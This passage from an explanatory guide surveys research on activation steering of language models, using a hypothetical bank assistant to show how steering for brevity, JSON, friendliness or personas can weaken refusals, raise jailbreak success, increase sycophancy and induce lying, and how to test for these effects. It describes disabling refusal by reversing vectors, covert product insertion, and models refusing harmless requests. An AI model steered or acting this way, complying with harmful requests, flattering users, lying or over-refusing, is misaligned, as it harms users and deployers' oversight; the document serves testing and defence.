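| Ordinary question | −2, answers | −1, answers | −3, answers |
| Harmless question that sounds suspicious | 1.5, answers | 2.5, refuses | 0.5, answers |
| Disguised harmful request | 2.5, refuses | 3.5, refuses | 1.5, answers |
| Openly harmful request | 4, refuses | 5, refuses | 3, refuses |

The upward shift changes only the model's response to the suspicious-sounding question, and the downward shift changes only its response to the disguised request. A deployer who tested only ordinary questions and openly harmful requests would detect neither shift.

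*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, a lack of ability or an unclear request. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Models may also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, describes research in which models still represented a request as harmful while answering it.

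### Where the refusal direction comes from

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) look for the source of the refusal direction in the data that developers use to fine-tune models for safety. These data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers. A difference-of-means vector built from the two groups points from compliance towards refusal, so adding it makes refusals more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely.

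The researchers tested this idea on Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and on Llama 3.1 8B, whose data is not. They built seven vectors, each from 128 refused and 128 answered requests. Three used safety data from Tülu's training and four used other datasets. They subtracted each vector on harmful prompts and added it on harmless ones, at a range of strengths. They scored each vector by the share of prompts that switched between refusal and answer at one or more strengths, averaged over the harmful and harmless sets.

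On Tülu, the vectors from its own training data averaged 0.96 and the others 0.89. This is weak evidence that a model's own training data are the best guide to its refusals, because the same three datasets also did better on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of them, and by a slightly larger margin (0.91 against 0.82). Within one dataset, the examples that Tülu's developers had left out of its training worked as well as those they had included (0.928 against 0.924).

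The results therefore show that some safety datasets produce better vectors than others, but not that a model's own data are special. Both models started from the same base model, which may explain why the same vectors worked on both. The high scores do not predict how often any one steering strength would work, because a prompt counted as flipped if at least one strength worked. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that teaching a model to refuse in more varied words can spread refusal over more directions, which makes refusal harder to disable by removing one direction.

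For a deployer, a vector's ability to increase or decrease refusals matters more than its origin. Xiong and colleagues made a compliance vector just by reversing a refusal vector, and a sign error in a configuration file would have the same result.

### Harmless aims that weaken refusals

Xiong and colleagues studied what happens when a developer steers a model for ordinary reasons. They built their compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with one reply that begins by refusing and one that begins by helping. To make models answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, they built a second vector from 400 instructions with and without a request for that format.

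Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests in Gemma 7B from 18 to 1 per cent, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON in Llama 2 7B from 61 to 74 per cent. But both also made the models less safe. On 400 openly harmful requests, the compliance vector raised the share that Llama 3 8B complied with from 2 to 38.5 per cent. The JSON vector raised it in Llama 2 7B from 0 to 11.5 per cent, even though a data format has no obvious connection with safety.

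The researchers also used two judge models to measure refusals on another set of harmful requests. Each cell below gives the percentage of refusals from the first judge, then the second.

| Model | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85 / 90 | 79 / 83 | 75 / 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 / 86 | 11 / 30 | 23 / 83 |
| Gemma 7B | 85 / 90 | 53 / 68 | 70 / 85 |

Both judges found fewer refusals in every steered model, but they disagreed widely about the size of the drop. In Llama 3, the compliance vector lowered the refusal rate by 14 percentage points according to one judge and 56 according to the other.

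An automated adversarial test drew harmful answers more often from steered models than from unsteered ones. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 77 per cent of requests without steering, 95 per cent with the compliance vector and 89 per cent with the JSON vector. In a smaller test of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, the compliance vector raised the rate from 62 to 84 per cent. On openly harmful requests, it raised the rate only from 0 to 6 per cent, or three answers out of 50.

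The results for the compliance vector may overstate the danger because the researchers chose its strength partly for a low refusal rate on harmful questions. A developer who tuned the vector on harmless questions might have settled on a weaker setting. This objection doesn't apply to the JSON vector, whose strength came from a formula. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports similar damage from vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

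Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to the first few tokens of an answer, where the steered and unsteered models differed most. A model usually starts either to apologise or to help in these tokens, and once it has started to help, it tends to continue. The researchers also mapped activations in two dimensions, and each vector moved about 60 per cent of harmful requests to the harmless side of the map. This is weaker evidence, because the two vectors moved nearly the same share of requests but had very different effects on refusals in Llama 3.

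Steering towards a personality trait can have similar effects. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On 100 openly harmful requests, steering typically changed the rate of harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. Under simple adversarial prompts, the changes often exceeded 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Compliance changed more in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones, even though the larger models were safer before steering.

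The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased harmful compliance, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems reduced it. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also reduced harmful compliance, but it sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models. A self-awareness vector increased harmful compliance and reduced false refusals, so a deployer who measured only false refusals would have considered it an improvement. Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap between the vectors and the refusal direction.

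### Steering that passed the ordinary checks

Developers sometimes steer a model specifically to reduce false refusals. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether they can do this without also making the model less safe. They call a vector specific if it changes the target behaviour and leaves everything else alone, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

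- General specificity means that unrelated abilities stay the same. Goyal and Daumé measured fluency, exam questions and mathematics problems.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay the same. For a vector that reduces false refusals, the main one is refusing openly harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also stay the same under changed conditions, such as adversarial prompts.

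For each kind, they subtracted the unsteered model's score from the steered model's. They tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. When building the vectors, they included examples of proper refusals so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. For the adversarial test, they combined 25 existing adversarial prompts with 100 harmful requests. The next table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors, as percentages before and after steering.

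| Model | Answers to harmless requests that sound harmful | Safe replies to openly harmful requests | Safe replies to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The steered models answered more harmless requests, and most of them refused openly harmful requests nearly as often as before. General abilities also held up for all but one of the five methods. A deployer who stopped testing there might have approved the vectors. But safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. (The paper's text describes the largest fall as 55 per cent because it measures the change relative to the unsteered score.)

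One of the five methods separates false refusals from proper ones by making their directions perpendicular. It changed safety on openly harmful requests by no more than 5 points, and improved it in most models, but safety fell by 9 to 25 points under adversarial prompts. Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial prompts make the model's activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. This probably explains the drop, because a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests then also affects the disguised harmful ones.

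They judge control specificity slightly too generously. They accept most of the small safety losses on openly harmful requests because the losses were not statistically significant. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was four more unsafe replies per 100, which would exceed a two-point limit if a larger test confirmed it.

A deployer can apply the same three categories to other vectors. For the bank's brevity vector, general specificity includes giving correct answers about fees, and control specificity includes answering harmless questions and refusing harmful ones. Robust specificity covers adversarial prompts and harmless questions in Spanish.

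### Testing for false refusals

The test for false refusals needs ordinary harmless requests and borderline ones, which are harmless but sound suspicious. Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions, can supply the ordinary requests, and XSTest, a public dataset for finding exaggerated caution, can supply the borderline ones. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used 100 prompts from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest.

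Their results show why a deployer needs both kinds of prompt. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B away from corrigibility, false refusals rose by 2 percentage points on Alpaca and by 6 on XSTest. If they had used only ordinary instructions, they would have missed most of the effect.

Public datasets contain few of the questions bank customers ask, so the bank also needs borderline requests from its own work. A customer might ask how fraudsters trick people into revealing their PINs so she can warn her mother. Another might ask how to get into his late wife's account. The assistant can't give him access, but it should explain how to report the death and what documents the bank needs.

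The bank should report false refusals separately for each topic and language. There is little evidence on languages other than English. *Minionese* notes that researchers first demonstrated the refusal direction in English, and all seven safety datasets in Bodin and colleagues' experiments were in English.

It should also report them by user group. Suppose 10 per cent of harmless messages come from customers who mention that they have recently moved to the country. Steering raises their false refusals from 3 to 11.2 per cent, and everyone else's from 3 to 3.2 per cent. The overall rate is

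0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 11.2 = 4 per cent,

which is within the bank's limit, although steering has almost quadrupled refusals for the new arrivals.

To find such effects, testers can write each question in two versions that differ only in a detail about the customer. The unsteered model may already treat the two versions differently, so the bank should compare how much steering changes the results for each version. In this example, steering adds 8.2 points for new arrivals and 0.2 for everyone else, so the extra effect on new arrivals is 8 points. Each group needs a large enough sample, as the earlier calculations showed.

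Testers also need a clear definition of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and acknowledged that this method has limitations. It would wrongly count a bank assistant as refusing if it said "I'm sorry to hear your card was stolen" and then explained how to block the card. It would also miss an assistant that told every customer to visit a branch without using a stock phrase. The bank should therefore sort replies into full answers, partial answers, refusals and unreadable text. Unreadable replies need their own category because a steered model that produces nonsense has neither refused nor helped the customer.

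### Testing for harmful compliance

The bank should start this test with openly harmful requests, including some specific to banking, such as requests for help taking over another customer's account.

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless if it is vague or wrong. Goyal and Daumé therefore counted how often the models complied and separately scored the content with a safety classifier. The bank could also ask its fraud investigators to read a sample of the replies, since a general classifier may not recognise a detail that would help a thief.

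Adversarial testers should be qualified, have permission to run the tests, and know how to handle dangerous material. They should work on a copy of the system that holds no customer data, restrict access to successful prompts and the replies, and report only rates to the wider team. If the bank has nobody suitable, it can hire outside specialists, but it should not ask the engineers who built the vector to run the only adversarial test.

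Testers need a fixed set of adversarial prompts and time to search for new ones. With the fixed set, they can compare the steered and unsteered models on identical prompts, but it may reveal only weaknesses that the unsteered model already had. When testers search for new weaknesses, they should spend the same amount of time on each model, because they will probably find more in whichever model they attack for longer.

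The bank should limit both the increase in unsafe replies and their final rate. The unsteered Llama 3.1 8B in Goyal and Daumé's study already gave unsafe replies to 45 per cent of adversarial prompts, so the assistant would be unsafe even if the vector left that rate unchanged. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test the steered configuration before release and again whenever they change the vector, the layers or the strength.

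### Repairing or restricting the vector

If the vector fails either test, the bank can lower the strength, rebuild the vector or go back to a prompt. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. Llama 3 complied with 36 per cent of openly harmful requests with the original vector and 5 per cent with the new one, close to the 4 per cent without steering. Under the automated adversarial test, compliance fell from 93 to 76 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without steering. The model still refused only 1 per cent of harmless requests. The result is promising for such a simple change, but it comes from one model.

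Removing the part of a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction is less effective. When Li and colleagues did this, the average change in harmful compliance shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci instead used training examples to search for the most damaging part of each vector, then removed that part. The table shows the average rate of harmful compliance (per cent) across three steered behaviours and seven kinds of test, six of them adversarial.

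| Version | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Damaging part removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effects. But in one case, false refusals on XSTest were still 3.2 points higher than without steering, which would exceed the bank's two-point limit.

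Li and Kasneci also showed that reducing harmful compliance without limiting false refusals can make a steered model refuse more harmless requests. Their search normally penalised both false refusals and any loss of the target behaviour. When they removed the penalty for false refusals while correcting the corrigibility vector in Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points. When they removed both penalties, harmful compliance fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but false refusals rose by 50 points. If they had reported only harmful compliance, this version would have looked the best.

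Another option is to steer only some requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a condition vector, c, which represents a class of input such as hate speech or legal advice. The software measures how closely the current activation lines up with c and adds the steering vector only if the similarity passes a threshold, θ:

h′ = h + αv if similarity > θ, and h′ = h otherwise.

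An operator can use this method to build rules such as "refuse anything that is not about legal advice". Lee and colleagues used a search to choose the threshold and layer, and for some layers the steering switched on below the threshold rather than above it.

The condition can miss harmful requests or react to harmless ones. Suppose the bank uses it to refuse requests for help with fraud, and 100 of the 100,000 messages it receives in a month are such requests. If the condition catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly reacts to 1 per cent of the other messages, the model would make 90 correct refusals and 999 false ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false refusals but let more harmful requests through.

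The condition may also respond to something other than the intended topic. Lee and colleagues built their harmful condition by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions from Alpaca. A vector built this way could partly reflect differences in writing style between the two sources. A customer who writes like the harmful examples might then trigger a refusal, while someone who makes a harmful request in an unusual style or another language might avoid one.

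Testers should therefore record whether the condition switched on as well as whether the model refused. They need requests just inside and just outside the condition's intended scope, in every language the bank serves. Once Lee and colleagues' condition switches on during an answer, the steering stays on for the rest of the generated text. If the bank uses a condition to limit its brevity vector to simple topics, the software should check the topic again at each new message. Testers can check this by asking about card limits and then reporting a theft in the same conversation.

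## Checking style and persona

A steering vector can change how every answer reads without affecting refusals. These changes fall into four kinds, and a test for one can easily miss the others.

| Kind of change | Example in the bank's assistant | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Shorter answers, more emoji | A program that counts words and symbols |
| Emotional tone | Cheerful, anxious or cold wording | People or a judge model comparing answers |
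| Inserted subjects | Praise for a savings account nobody asked about | Counts of names over many answers |
| Character traits | Flattery, such as agreeing with a customer who is wrong | Claims that the bank knows to be true or false |

People notice steered tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people give over 7,000 ratings to texts that a Llama 3 model wrote while steered towards six emotions. Moderate steering strengthened the intended emotion and kept the text comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and almost absent for surprise. Automatic quality scores had an average correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so the bank should check its judge model against human ratings for the particular tone it wants.

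The best-known subject inserted by steering is the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified an internal feature that responds to mentions of the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The model also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic labelled the model a research demonstration and took it offline after 24 hours.

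An operator with something to sell would want a much less obvious effect. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works product names into a model's answers. It finds advertisements that suit the user's question. Once the model has begun to write an advertised name by itself, the software makes the rest of that name more likely. It changes token probabilities, not activations, so it isn't activation steering, but a user would see the same kind of result. Each mention fits its context, so a reviewer who reads a few answers may see nothing odd. The reviewer needs to count product mentions across many answers, including answers to questions about things the operator or its partners sell.

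### Why style is more than cosmetic

Readers judge an answer partly by its tone. "You'll be absolutely fine using your card there!" sounds more certain than "Your card should work there", although both are based on the same information.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how one style affects others in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*. They surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and picked out 12 common style instructions, such as "concise", "friendly" and "expert". They gave these instructions to three models, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, in 200 conversations, half about tasks and half about daily life. For each conversation, a model wrote five answers under each instruction and one under a neutral prompt. A judge model compared each styled answer with the neutral one and chose which showed a given quality more strongly. A win rate of 50 per cent for the styled answers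 means the instruction made no difference to that quality.

Asking for concise answers lowered the win rate to 25.6 per cent for expertise and 23.2 per cent for helpfulness. Some effects were asymmetric. Asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient (66.0 per cent), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

These figures describe how the answers appeared to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and no human users rated them. Longer answers also tended to seem friendlier and more empathetic, so the model's judgments may partly reflect length rather than other qualities. The bank can check for this by repeating its comparisons on pairs of answers of similar length.

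All of these results come from prompting. Cho and colleagues used steering only in a smaller test, where they tried to restore a quality that an instruction had damaged. They chose five pairs of instruction and damaged quality and compared two repairs for each. The prompt repair asked for both qualities, while the steering repair kept the original instruction and added a difference-of-means vector for the damaged quality. Each cell below gives win rates in per cent for the original instruction, the prompt repair and the steering repair, in that order.

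| Requested style and damaged quality | Model | Requested style | Damaged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | Llama 3 8B | 81 / 48 / 37 | 28 / 71 / 66 |
| Efficient, helpful | Llama 3 8B | 53 / 39 / 32 | 29 / 95 / 94 |
| Curious, empathetic | Llama 3 8B | 82 / 93 / 94 | 44 / 88 / 82 |
| Engaging, impartial | Qwen3-8B | 98 / 99 / 95 | 30 / 48 / 47 |
| Polite, efficient | Qwen3-8B | 70 / 98 / 96 | 44 / 64 / 46 |

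Steering restored most of the damaged qualities, but in the first two pairs it weakened the requested style more than the prompt did. The experiment never steered a model towards concision, so it can't show that the bank's brevity vector would make the assistant seem less expert, but it does give the bank a good reason to check.

### Which traits respond to steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for inducing and monitoring character traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an automated process that turns a written description of a trait into contrasting answers, filters them and extracts a vector. An operator can add the vector to induce the trait, or monitor the trait without adding anything by taking the reading along the vector, as in the earlier toy example.

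Monitoring gets harder when another vector is active. A friendliness vector that overlaps with the flattery vector shifts the flattery reading on every answer, whether or not the text becomes more flattering, so the bank still has to examine the answers.

Bas and Novak used the same general method to compare 50 behaviours in a study that later appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that asked for it and five that asked for the opposite or for neutral behaviour, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. Sycophancy was among the traits for which steering most outperformed prompting. For stock characters such as pirates, however, steering averaged 67.1 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for prompting. They suggest that a vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. Among formatting behaviours, steering produced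 double spacing well but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

The ranking of these groups is uncertain. Personality traits had the highest average score, but in the paper's experiment on steering strength they peaked lower than stock characters and formatting did. Bas and Novak found that the distance between the two sets of examples did not predict how well a vector worked (the correlation was −0.045), so a deployer can't use that distance as a shortcut for judging a vector.

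As with refusals, a vector's name is an unreliable guide to its effect. Kelkar and colleagues tested whether ready-made vectors for general roles changed how often a model sided with a user's stated opinion on philosophical questions. Vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate reduced this agreement in both Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. On average, they achieved 68 per cent of a purpose-built vector's reduction in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. But steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not reliably increase agreement. Steering towards a scientist reduced agreement in Gemma, while in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from the scientist to get the same result.

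Random vectors also reduced agreement in Qwen, though by widely varying amounts. Some of the apparent effect there may come simply from disturbing the model.

### Friendliness and false agreement

A friendlier assistant might be less likely to contradict people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this in five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They had a language model rewrite real chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies.

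On questions with no false belief or emotion, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Among the emotions and situations tested, sadness widened the gap most.

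Standard tests showed little sign of the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models to give cold, direct replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, rather than fine-tuning in general.

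This study used fine-tuning and, in a further test, system prompts, which had smaller and less consistent effects. It did not test steering vectors, but since two quite different methods produced the problem, the bank should expect that steering might too.

The size of the risk also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models playing more and less agreeable characters and found baseline flattery scores from 0.12 to 1.00. A model that already agrees with everything can't score any higher, so the bank may have an assistant it shouldn't release even if the steering vector doesn't raise the score.

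Customer satisfaction is a poor test for flattery, just as it is for hidden promotion. Stanford University (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which people who used agreeable chatbots for personal advice became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but still preferred those chatbots.

### Testing a friendlier assistant

Suppose customers find the bank's assistant cold. No prompt has solved the problem, so the bank builds a vector for friendliness. It runs the steered and unsteered models on the same conversations and makes five checks.

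The first check is a blind comparison. Raters see 400 pairs of answers in random order, without labels, and say which answer is friendlier, or that they are about the same. Other raters say which answer seems more expert, more certain and more impartial. These should be different people who don't know that the bank is testing friendliness, because an obviously warm answer would otherwise tell them which model wrote it. If a tie counts as half a win, the margin of error for a win rate near 50 per cent is at most about

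1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or five percentage points.

Some pairs should compare the unsteered model with one steered by a random vector of the same size, because random steering can also change the ratings. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) made a chat character more distant by steering one neuron in a 4-billion-parameter model. One judge model's average distance rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.17 to 2.92, but steering randomly chosen neurons equally hard also raised it, to between 1.50 and 1.83.

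For the second check, a program counts the brands, products and people that the model mentions before the customer does. A friendliness vector could easily pick up an unwanted subject from its examples. If sales staff wrote the friendly examples and often recommended the bank's premium account, the difference of means would include some of that recommendation. The bank should list in advance the names that matter most, including its own products, its partners, its competitors and politicians. If a name that isn't on the list becomes more common, the bank can repeat the count on new questions.

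The third check measures agreement with false claims, such as "There's no fee for using my card abroad, is there?" *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives its judge model a definition of sycophancy that also covers excessive praise and validation, but agreement with a false claim is easier to score reliably. Each claim needs a neutral version and one in which the customer is upset. The bank should also include true claims, because a vector could reduce false agreement by making the model contradict everybody. Kelkar and colleagues ran this test on eight true and eight false claims, and Qwen answered all 16 correctly when steered towards the sceptic or the judge. With only 16 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent.

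Next, the bank tests the model's tone in distressing conversations, such as those about a death, a fraud or an unpayable debt. Staff who handle such cases should check the answers for misplaced cheerfulness and missing help. A change in tone can also keep the model from doing its task. When Chawla and Dhiman asked their distant character for nine times six, it sometimes replied, "Who cares about math".

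Finally, the bank checks whether the friendly style persists when a customer asks for a different one, for example by writing "Just the steps, please, no small talk". The request changes only the text, and the software keeps adding the vector to every answer. The two can conflict, as in Cho and colleagues' repair test, where Llama's win rate for concision fell from 81 to 37 per cent once they added the vector for expertise. Testers should check the next answer and one five messages later, because the model might comply at first and then drift back.

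The next table gives a pass condition for each check and some invented results. Where a condition limits a change, the upper 95 per cent bound on that change must be within the limit.

| Check | Pass condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison, 400 pairs | Friendlier in at least 65% of pairs; win rates for expertise, certainty and impartiality between 40% and 60%, including the margin of error | Friendlier 78%, expert 48%, certain 52%, impartial 47%: pass |
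| Named brands and people, 2,000 questions | No listed name appears in over 1 percentage point more of the answers | Largest rise, premium account, 1.0% to 1.2%: pass |
| False claims, 400 in each version | Agreement rises by no more than 3 points in either version | Neutral 6% to 7%: pass. Upset 7% to 13%: fail |
| True claims, 400 in each version | Confirmation falls by no more than 3 points in either version | No change: pass |
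| Distressing conversations, 300 | No jokes, emoji or cheerful openings, and no missing urgent advice | None found: pass |
| Request for another style, 300 conversations | Compliance falls by no more than 5 points, at once or five messages later | 94% to 92% at once, 91% to 89% later: pass |

The vector fails, although customers would probably like it. If the bank had tested only neutral claims, it would have approved an assistant that agrees with upset customers' mistakes almost twice as often as before. The bank could try a lower strength or rebuild the vector from examples in which a friendly employee corrects a customer. It could also switch the steering off when a customer seems upset, if the software detects distress reliably.

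## Checking that answers are still correct

An assistant can answer every question pleasantly and still quote the wrong fee. Steering can damage the content of its answers in three ways.

| Failure | Example from the bank | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong answers | An insider steers the assistant to understate fees | Questions with known answers on the targeted subject |
| Accuracy lost as a side effect | A vector for brevity leaves out the exception to a rule | Questions with known answers in every category |
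| Garbled text | Excessive strength makes the assistant repeat one word | A fluency score, perplexity or a quick look |

Checks of the writing reliably detect only garbled text. The nonsense that Ye and colleagues produced was false but readable, and the bank's reassuring answer about free card payments earned the highest possible combined score.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, then

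perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, the measure Taimeskhanov and colleagues used. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. Testers usually measure a steered model's perplexity on ordinary human-written text, because a badly damaged model predicts such text poorly.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that vectors built to stop a model from fabricating can sharply raise its perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. With vectors read at the last token of the prompt, perplexity was about 5 at a steering strength of 0.5 and about 14 at 1.5. With vectors read from the model's responses, it was about 8 at 0.5 but reached 276 and 401 at 1.5. Random vectors left perplexity close to its normal level.

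A wrong fact barely affects perplexity. Suppose the bank uses the unsteered model to score a 20-token answer about card fees, and the perplexity is 4. If the answer gives the wrong percentage, the probability of that one token might fall from 0.30 to 0.10. The perplexity then becomes

4 × 3^(1/20) ≈ 4.2,

and two correct answers could easily differ by more than that.

### Steering towards the truth and away from it

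Early work on steering and correctness aimed to make models more truthful. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) began with evidence that a model can represent the right answer internally and still write a wrong one. Simple classifiers that read the activations of LLaMA 7B distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's own accuracy in answering the same questions.

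The researchers then added vectors to selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Each vector pointed from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In a separate test on LLaMA, steering in a random direction raised it only from 30.5 to 31.2 per cent, so the direction mattered.

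Some of the improvement in truthfulness can come from the model saying less. Stronger steering made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as a true answer. In Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA, steering raised the share of true answers from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but judging by the published scores, the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent.

A truthfulness vector also supplies a vector for falsehood, because

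−(mean of true − mean of false) = mean of false − mean of true.

Subtracting the first vector is the same as adding a difference-of-means vector built to produce false answers. One method that Li, Patel and colleagues tested finds a direction without using labelled answers. That direction is equally likely to point towards truth or falsehood, so they needed labelled answers to determine which. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still builds its truthfulness vectors from correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, so a reversed sign remains a risk with current methods.

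Reversing a steering vector isn't guaranteed to reverse its effect, because later layers transform whatever steering adds. The most direct evidence that it can comes from *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), which built vectors for lying and honesty in Llama 3.1 8B from 200 pairs of prompts. When a prompt told the model to lie, it answered honestly 20 per cent of the time. Steering towards honesty raised this to 60 per cent, and steering towards lying lowered it to zero.

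The fall to zero doesn't show that a vector alone would make the model lie in reply to an ordinary question, because the prompts already asked for lies. The researchers also had the model play a salesperson negotiating with a buyer over three rounds. Steering towards dishonesty raised sales at the most dishonest end of the scale, but at most levels of honesty it offered no better trade-off between honesty and sales than prompting did.

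Steering aimed at hallucination has more support. Bas and Novak found that it worked much better than prompting, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses hallucination vectors to draw out rare bad answers and estimate how often they occur.

A general knowledge test may give a deployer little reason to suspect that a steering vector encourages lying. When Huan and colleagues steered their model towards lying at half strength, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 61.3 to 57.1 per cent. Steering towards honesty at the same strength also lowered accuracy, to 59.4 per cent.

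### Accuracy lost to other kinds of steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about accidental damage. The paper tests Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written request such as "be concise" into a steering intervention. The tool generates contrasting examples, finds the sparse autoencoder components that distinguish them and sets new values for those components.

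The researchers chose three MMLU questions from each subject, 171 in total, and asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason in writing before answering. They tried 14 requested behaviours, from humorous to misleading. For each behaviour, they tested the model unmodified, with a prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both, which produced 9,576 answers per model. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

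| Model and measure | Unmodified | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points and the larger model's by about 12, while prompting didn't lower either. Prompting also changed behaviour much less, so the two methods weren't compared at equal effect. But the stronger change in behaviour doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, because on the smaller model, combining prompting with steering changed behaviour more than Auto Steer did and left accuracy higher.

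The averages hide large differences between behaviours. On the smaller model, steering towards an educational style lowered accuracy to 24.7 per cent, about what guessing between four options would give. Humour lowered it to 32.2 per cent. Steering towards concision left it at 60.8 per cent, but with only 171 questions the margin of error is about seven points either way, too wide for the bank to check a three-point limit.

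Much of the lost accuracy probably came from garbled text. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model gave no final choice in the required form, and such answers were often incoherent. Across all answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30. Accuracy was 30 to 35 per cent for the least coherent answers and 70 to 90 per cent for the most coherent. A coherence check would therefore catch the worst damage but still pass many wrong answers.

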